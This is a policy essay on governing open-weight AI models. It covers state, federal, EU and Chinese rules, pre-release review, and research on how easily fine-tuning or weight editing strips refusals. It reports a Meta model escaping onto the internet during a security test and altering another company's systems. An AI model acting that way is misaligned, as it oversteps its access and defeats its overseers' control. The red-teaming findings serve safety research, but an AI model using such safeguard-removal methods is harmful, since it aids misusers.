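California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models big enough to qualify at a handful in 2026 and says analysts project about 30 by 2027.

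All three laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, which clearly covers publishing weights. By the time a frontier developer publishes a model's weights, it must also publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. It must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks. The laws let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

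California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028. Large developers must then hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two states' laws. New York will also require large developers to file a statement of who they are and who owns them. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains a similar requirement.

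California and Illinois also protect employees who report a serious danger. That protection could be especially useful before an open release, when the developer can still cancel the release.

Once the weights are public, the developer's main remaining duty is to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps when the developer can't see how people use its model. Hochul wrote in her approval message for the original New York act that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act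 doesn't include this statement, but it doesn't require developers to report facts they don't have.

The definition of an incident leaves out much of the misuse that people worry about with open weights. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to or modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but a licence such as MIT authorises everyone to modify them. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Harm on this scale from weapons of mass destruction counts if the model gave expert-level help. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so a billion-dollar attack that a skilled criminal closely supervised would apparently not count.

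The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not another company's open-weight model. This limits arguments based on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

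None of the three laws requires a developer to recall a model, shut down copies or issue a corrected version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only hosts or builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under New York's act. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model would apparently have to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP of their own to become a frontier developer.

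Start-ups with less revenue must publish a report and disclose incidents, but the civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. The New York and Illinois laws specify that they create no right for injured people to sue. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

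New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The reach of California's law abroad is less clear. Crowell & Moring take all three laws to cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, while JD Supra takes California's to cover only developers that train models there. The text of SB 53, California's law, contains no such limit, which favours the broader reading. Under either reading, a penalty would be hard to collect from a foreign company with no American assets.

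Congress could replace some of these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, would set a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### The voluntary federal layer

At the federal level, testing before release depends on agreements with developers. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without an agreement, but only after the model was released.

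The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary cooperation, including in an executive order of June 2026. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the administration's safety review programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which campaigned against restrictions on Chinese open models. He warns that little about the programme is public, and calls it voluntary in name only because companies that refuse may fear export controls or other retaliation.

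MacCarthy uses Meta as an example of why the exclusion is odd. The company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as he describes, deciding to publish the weights would be enough to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the review, even though Meta would be less able to correct a mistake after release.

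The White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and outside auditors. It is not legally enforceable, and the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models did not sign it.

### One model, three parties

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights under the MIT licence after the new liability rules take effect. A software company in Lisbon fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of security work, which also weakens its refusals, and posts the result. A man in Brazil runs that version on a rented server and uses it to break into a hospital in Spain. The hospital's systems fail, and a patient is injured as a result.

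The laboratory's model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the laboratory should have notified the European Commission, appointed a representative in the EU, tested the model, and reduced its risks. If the laboratory learns of the attack, it may have to report it as a serious incident. The Commission can fine the laboratory but may struggle to collect if it has no European assets.

The laboratory could have avoided these duties by clearly excluding the EU market. A company further down the supply chain can then become the provider, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). For example, a Lisbon firm that put the model into a product for European customers could take on obligations for a model it hadn't built.

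If the laboratory doesn't exclude the EU, the Lisbon company almost certainly has no provider duties. Its 1,000 examples might come to two million tokens, against perhaps 30 trillion in the original training. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing, so the company used about one fifteen-millionth of the original computing, far below the threshold of one third.

The American state laws don't apply, because the laboratory used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If it had used 2 × 10²⁶, it would have had to publish a report before release and, if its revenue was high enough, a safety framework. But it still wouldn't have had to report the attack, since one injury is far below the reporting threshold and a person directed the hacking.

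The patient's best claim is probably against the Lisbon company, which is easy to sue in a European court and may count as a manufacturer because it modified the model. The company would argue that it did not supply the model commercially, or that a criminal's misuse does not make a security tool defective. The laboratory could make the same arguments and also blame the fine-tuning.

The man in Brazil committed a crime and could be prosecuted if the police found him. Brazil doesn't extradite its native-born citizens, so he would probably have to stand trial there. His server company may have his payment details, but none of these laws required it to ask who he was.

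| Rule | Duties by publication | Duties after publication | Persons bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, open models without systemic risk | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Cooperate with regulators | Provider, including one outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, document and test the model, reduce risks, protect the weights | Keep documents and risk assessments current, report serious incidents, respond to requests to withdraw or recall | Provider, whether or not the model is open |
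| EU AI Act, modified models | Document the changes; full systemic-risk duties where that class applies | The same duties, as far as they continue | Modifier that uses more than a third of the original computing power |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None specific to publication | Compensate individuals for certain harms from defects | Commercial manufacturers, including some modifiers and companies that build the model into a product |
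| California SB 53 | Transparency report; for large developers, also a framework and risk summaries | Report critical incidents; large developers review the framework yearly | Frontier developers, with penalties only for large ones |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, plus an ownership statement from large developers | Report incidents within 72 hours; large developers review the framework and renew the statement | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
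| Illinois SB 315, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Transparency report; for large developers, also a framework and an ownership statement | Report incidents within 72 hours; annual audits for large developers | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| Federal agreements and White House accord | Testing, internal controls and outside audits, as agreed | Whatever the company has agreed to continue | Companies that sign, with no legal enforcement of the accord |

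## The case for stopping dangerous models from being published

California and New York both came close to forbidding developers to publish models that posed an unreasonable risk, but dropped the idea. People who still favour it point out that publication can't be undone. If a developer wrongly holds a model back, it can publish the model a month later and users have lost only that month, but if it wrongly publishes, copies will circulate for as long as anyone wants to run them. Most of the controls that would normally catch a mistake only work when a company hosts the model, so the decision to publish is the last one that anyone can enforce for every copy at once.

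A developer should therefore want more evidence that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before selling access to it through an API. This doesn't imply that dangerous models are common or that developers should never publish weights.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for this position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. They accepted that open release had been good for software and for most AI. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because anyone could remove the safeguards. They wanted developers to assess the risks before release, including those from fine-tuned versions, and to look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as special access for outside researchers.

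Those substitutes preserve some benefits better than others. Researchers with special access can check a developer's claims about its model, but their access doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines. The amount of benefit lost under the policy therefore depends on how many models it covers.

### A pre-publication review, step by step

The joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is among the most detailed current versions of such a review. Tse and colleagues would review only open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the best in existence, so a phone app that diagnoses cassava disease wouldn't need a review.

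They also leave out the danger that a model escapes human control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That seems generous to open release, since nobody can shut down a published model.

Next, the reviewer decides whose misuse to worry about. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups:

- Ordinary users run the model as they find it and copy published tricks for getting past refusals.
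- Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available fine-tuning tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build complex software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the developer.

Ordinary users can download a version of a model that a professional team has already stripped of its refusals. Only one team has to manage this, so a model isn't safe to publish just because most people couldn't modify it themselves.

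*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing the imagined attacker more exactly, by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write this description down before testing, as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial. Without it, a reassuring result is hard to interpret. If a tester with a week and a few hundred dollars gets nothing dangerous out of a model, that is weak evidence about what a group with a year and half a million dollars could do.

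Because refusals are so easy to remove, the reviewer then attacks the model by fine-tuning it on harmful tasks or editing its weights directly, and measures what it can do afterwards. Outside auditors need the full weights to do this. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so ordinary tests become more misleading as models grow.

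Such tampering tests give a much better estimate of what a misuser could extract than simply asking the model does. They have been described as giving a tighter upper bound, but that is a little too strong, because someone with more skill or patience could still extract more.

The reviewer then compares the results with a threshold, which is lower than for a closed model. Tse and colleagues want the reviewer to set it by weighing together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. The same model might therefore be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next, if hospitals and power companies have repaired their software in between. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on judgment, and the person judging usually works for a company that wants to publish the model.

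The outcome is one of three zones. A developer may publish a green model, including when it expects others to modify it maliciously. It suspends the release of a red one. Yellow is the difficult zone. For a hosted model, a developer would normally handle a yellow result with identity checks on customers and filters on requests, and neither survives publication. Tse and colleagues suggest limited access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users only, or an API service while the developer makes up its mind about the weights. (Approved downloads are the weakest of these, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked within about a week.)

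A staged release goes through these options in order. Z.ai gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened its API, and published the weights last. This is better than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which published another set of weights at each stage, because Z.ai could have stopped before the last stage without publishing any weights.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again whenever they change the training data, the tools or the form of release, and to review several releases together. Ten successive releases that each raise a risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total, although no single increase looks alarming.

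### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden string of text. In both cases they used reinforcement learning, which improves a model at a task by rewarding it for success. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time.

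The altered gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as "High". Compared with other open-weight models, the altered model increased what was possible in biology at most slightly. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release.

The margins were sometimes small. According to the threat-actor taxonomy, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

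The attack in this test was probably stronger than most that would follow, because OpenAI knows how to train its own models and has far more computing power than almost any misuser. But the comparison with o3 needs some care, because o3 was behind OpenAI's filters and monitoring. A slightly less capable open model could still be more useful to somebody whom OpenAI would have cut off. The comparison with the "High" level doesn't have this problem, but OpenAI chose that level and decided whether its model had reached it.

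A larger difficulty is deciding what to do when tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous. The taxonomy quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 was a closed model, so Anthropic could keep monitoring how people used it.

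The effect of a rule against publishing dangerous models depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Developers may never be able to publish a frontier model if they must show that it is safe, while most models will probably get through if a regulator must show that they are dangerous. Seger and colleagues' argument from irreversibility is a reason to put the burden on developers, but it doesn't establish how much evidence would be enough.

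### Abilities that arrive after the review

A review measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time, but published weights remain in circulation as tools improve. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that leave the base model unchanged "non-model gains". Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which sells access to closed models, and the others work at GovAI.

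One such gain comes from using more computation on each answer. A Qwen model with four billion parameters matched o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when researchers had it produce many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Within limits, users who are willing to wait can therefore get more from a weaker model.

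People also build better software around models. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system on top of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues point out that once someone works out how to build such a system, the method spreads freely and cheaply.

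Finally, some actors have resources that no tester can access, such as secret lists of software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. A government that combines these with an open model may gain abilities that the developer could not have measured.

Goemans and colleagues think testers should ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A host can repeat that test every few months and tighten access if the answer changes, but a publisher of open weights can't withdraw them after release, so it has to judge beforehand what actors could get out of the model for as long as it remains useful.

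Still, an improvement to an old open model matters less if newer models already do better without it, and defenders can use the improved tools too. Goemans and colleagues also accept that testing models before release remains worthwhile, but they claim it becomes less sufficient as more of the progress happens after release.

### One publisher is enough

Suppose that reviews work well and most developers respect the results. Eight developers could publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the chance that at least one does is about 57%.

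This can happen even if all eight developers sincerely want to withhold dangerous models, because each might have a 10% chance of wrongly judging this one safe. The most optimistic developer then decides whether the model is published. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

The assumption of independence probably makes the figure too high, because developers read each other's test results and may well make the same mistakes. If all eight always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 10%. But competition pushes the figure up, because once a rival has published a similar model, a developer that holds back loses customers and protects very few people.

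A rule that covers only some developers helps, but less than one might hope. If a law reliably stops five of the eight, the other three still give a 27% chance of a release. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, raises this objection by asking whether controlling access to one provider controls an ability at all, or only decides who has to look for it elsewhere. The institute thinks that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos in spring 2026 tested this, and that they did not contain the ability for long.

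Supporters of restraint can reasonably reply that delay is useful. If each developer has a 10% chance of publishing in any one year, the first release comes after about 1.8 years on average with eight possible publishers, and about 3.7 years with three. Defenders could use the extra time, often called the adaptation buffer, to prepare.

The other reply is that there could be far fewer than eight independent decisions. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and most of them are in the United States or China. If each of those two governments decided for all its developers, and each had a 10% chance of allowing the model's release, the chance of a release would be 19% instead of 57%. But both governments would have to want to control publication and be able to do it.

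### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so limits on publication would achieve little unless the Chinese government also adopted them. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026).

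On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

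A model's weights, source code and architecture would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

The first threshold is practically the same as the one in the American state laws. The second catches very large models that stay under the first because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as above it. A new model the size of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would be well below it and could need a licence only because of its training or its ranking. The ranking test is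 the least predictable of the three, because a model may enter or leave the top ten after its developer finishes it but before the developer exports it.

Separate entries in the draft would ban exports of models trained on what China calls core data, whose disclosure could gravely damage the state or the economy, and require licences for models trained on important data, a lower category. Both law firms treat the important-data test as separate from the size test, and they seem more likely to be right than The Straits Times, which treats the two as a single condition.

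Foreigners could still use even the restricted models through an API, an app or a website without an export licence, but a company would need one to install such a model on servers abroad. Beijing would in effect be adopting structured access, letting foreigners use Chinese models as long as the weights stay in China.

The draft treats open release much more gently. It exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source release, which concedes little because no ministry could recall those copies. For new open-source exports of restricted technologies, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences once the company has registered the export, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. If the final rules keep that promise, a Chinese laboratory could publish a two-trillion-parameter model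 simply by registering the export.

In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute asks whether automatic licensing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. With a registration requirement, the ministry at least learns who is about to publish what. That may be all the power officials need in a country where they can call in the heads of three AI companies for a talk.

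Automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, so they would not cover a model that falls under one of the proposed prohibitions. One prohibition covers AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Regulators might apply this to a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking, so a cautious developer would make its model worse at hacking before publishing it.

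Some developers have done roughly that. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The timing suggests that the draft had an effect, but these companies had other reasons too. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which was bad publicity for Chinese laboratories in general. Alibaba also earns money by selling access to models that people can't download.

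The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. But one part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that companies must register the licensing of model weights for use abroad, for example. It is less clear whether they must also register weights posted publicly under an MIT licence, and Akin considers the scope of the requirement unsettled.

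In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from October, CNAS read the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. That is possible, but Chinese developers can still publish weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation.

Beijing's motives are mixed too. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies, such as rare-earth processing, where Chinese dominance gives the government leverage over other countries. A government that withholds models for leverage may allow publication again when that becomes more useful, regardless of what the models can do.

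### The American argument over a ban

In Washington, too, the debate has been partly about safety and partly about competition with China. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. He had little doubt that the Trump administration would put some Chinese technology firms on the Entity List, so that money invested in leading American models would be safer. American firms need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to companies on that list. Listing a laboratory might make its next model harder to train, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

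A ban on open weights could mean at least three things. Congress could forbid American developers to publish them, which would not affect Chinese models. It could forbid American websites and cloud companies to distribute certain models, which would make those models less convenient to get. Or it could forbid people to run them, and the government would then need a way to find out what is on private machines. The first option is the easiest to enforce and the one Seger and colleagues' argument most directly supports, but it does the least about the publishers who currently lead.

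This is the main complaint of Just Security, an American online journal of law and policy, which argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China. In August, Brookings, another Washington think tank, opposed a ban on Chinese models. It argued that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compared them to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and raise prices there. The comparison is fair on competition, but it doesn't address the risk that someone could use a model to design a pathogen, because cars don't carry that risk.

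Companies that build on open models have a more practical worry about being locked in to a single provider. In a letter of 24 July that Microsoft (2026) published, industry signatories argued that organisations need assurance against this and that open weights help to provide it. They conceded that the risks are real but called prohibition the wrong response, partly because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

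Microsoft sells cloud services on which customers run such models, so it isn't neutral. The worry is still reasonable, because the June order had cut off Anthropic's customers six weeks earlier. Nobody can take back open weights once they are published, which frightens people but is also why the signatories want them.

Open models can also create dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecommunications. In Sharma's account, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell products and services around them, and end up with dependent customers. If she is right, an American ban on publishing would make things worse for countries that want to avoid relying on either a few American services or a few Chinese suppliers, because they would lose access to American open models while the Chinese ones remained available.

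If the review covers only models near the frontier, businesses can still download the previous year's best models, and most would probably manage with those. Some wouldn't, including security teams whose opponents have the newest models. The older models will also be available only if their developers agree to publish them eventually, so a policy of delay needs a date or a test that ends the delay.

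### Whether a ban would survive the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something that has not been shown to be unlawful. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

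The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting the code online could count as exporting it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption code. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court made a final ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

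Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, and the judges in Bernstein considered that important. People don't read a file of 753 billion weights to learn what its author thinks. But researchers study weights and publish modified ones to share what they have learned, and a model's output is language.

Even if weights are speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule about models that can carry out cyberattacks might succeed on similar grounds if it is narrow and the government has evidence of the danger. A rule against all open weights, or against weights simply because they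 are Chinese, would be much harder to defend.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system for speech must provide a quick decision and prompt court review, and must put the burden of proof on the censor. Because the release of model weights can't be undone, it seems that the developer should have to show that a model is safe. Under *Freedman*, the government would instead have to show that it is dangerous, and do so quickly. The June order against Anthropic, which a single bureau issued without review by any other agency, would be a poor template for such a system.

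Chinese laboratories have no First Amendment rights in China, but American websites that distribute their models' weights have rights of their own, and so do the people who want to download the weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. To restrict Chinese models, the government would have to convince a court that a downloadable model is more like a hazardous machine than a foreign pamphlet.

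## The case for safeguards that stay in the weights

Much of the dispute about banning publication would be unnecessary if developers could make models that were safe to publish. A developer that releases a model loses its filters and monitoring, but anything it has trained into the weights is included in every copy. If a published model couldn't help anybody make a biological weapon, however they modified it, fear of such weapons would be little reason to control who downloads it.

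A safeguard in the weights doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier example, half of misusers switched to an open model, the gates stopped 90% of what the others attempted, and 55% of misuse remained. If a safeguard inside the open model stopped a share w of the people who switch, the remaining misuse would be

(1 − s)(1 − g) + s(1 − w)

With w at 0.8, remaining misuse is 0.05 + 0.10, or 15%. But if somebody publishes a copy without the safeguard after release, w drops towards zero for everyone who can find that copy, and remaining misuse climbs back towards 55%. Supporters of this approach therefore have to show that safeguards inside the weights can withstand deliberate modification, a property called tamper resistance.

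### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text. The developer shows it harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines such requests. The model still has the knowledge to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. An attacker can remove the wrapper with little training because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

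Unlearning is also applied after a model's main training, and it targets the knowledge itself. One common method pushes the model's internal activity on a dangerous topic towards random noise while keeping its activity on other topics unchanged. Another, called circuit breaking, redirects the activity so that it no longer resembles the activity the topic used to produce. Both make the model answer badly on the chosen topic. But Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge without removing it.

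Some safeguard developers also train models directly to resist tampering. They simulate attacks during training, observe how the safeguard fails, and adjust the weights so that the next attack is less effective. They aim to make removing the safeguard cost nearly as much as training a new model.

In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which should be harder than uncovering knowledge the model already has.

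### How well refusals hold up

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters in nine ways. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In preliminary tests on larger models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 0.88 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93, so greater size doesn't seem to protect a model from these attacks.

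Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition was sensible because, without it, one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired may comply with any request without giving a criminal much useful help. The scores still measure how helpful an answer looks, and nobody checked whether the advice would work.

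Many copies of open-weight models with the refusals removed are already in circulation. In his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said Hugging Face had about 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, mention hundreds made from gpt-oss alone.

These figures count available copies, many of which may have hardly any users. The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns images. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders prefer open models for generating sexual abuse images of children because they can run the models on their own devices without moderation.

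### Why earlier defences disappointed

Researchers have spent several years trying to make safeguards harder to remove, but most of their results did not hold up when other people tested them. They usually measure a safeguard by how many fine-tuning steps it withstands. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When outsiders attacked such defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues cite cases where fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke an unlearning method.

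TAR, a well-known defence, trains a model against simulated tampering. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the safeguard still failed, lowering the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.76. The defended model also scored only about 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the original, though some of that drop came from the model not giving its answers in the requested format. A developer would struggle to sell a model that performed so poorly.

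Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves and found none that resisted all the attacks while preserving the models' abilities. A defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but made almost no difference against the full attack. The original researchers may have been more optimistic because they designed several of these defences with weak attacks in mind, though people who download a model can use stronger ones.

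### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported much better results from filtering training data. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on data without text about the biology most relevant to weapons.

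Their filter could run in two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list, such as "pathogen". In the second, a small language model checked whether the flagged documents were really about the dangerous topics. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main phase of training, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. One version used both stages in a shorter final phase, which kept more ordinary science in the training data.

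O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to clean up the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder format that prevented comparison of the options, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

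O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

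Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this at first, but every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the information.

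It's unclear how serious this is. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. But finding it takes knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that experts search the web better than beginners do, and they expect the same of models, though they knew of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a model that knows no virology would be of little help with research to an amateur who doesn't know any either.

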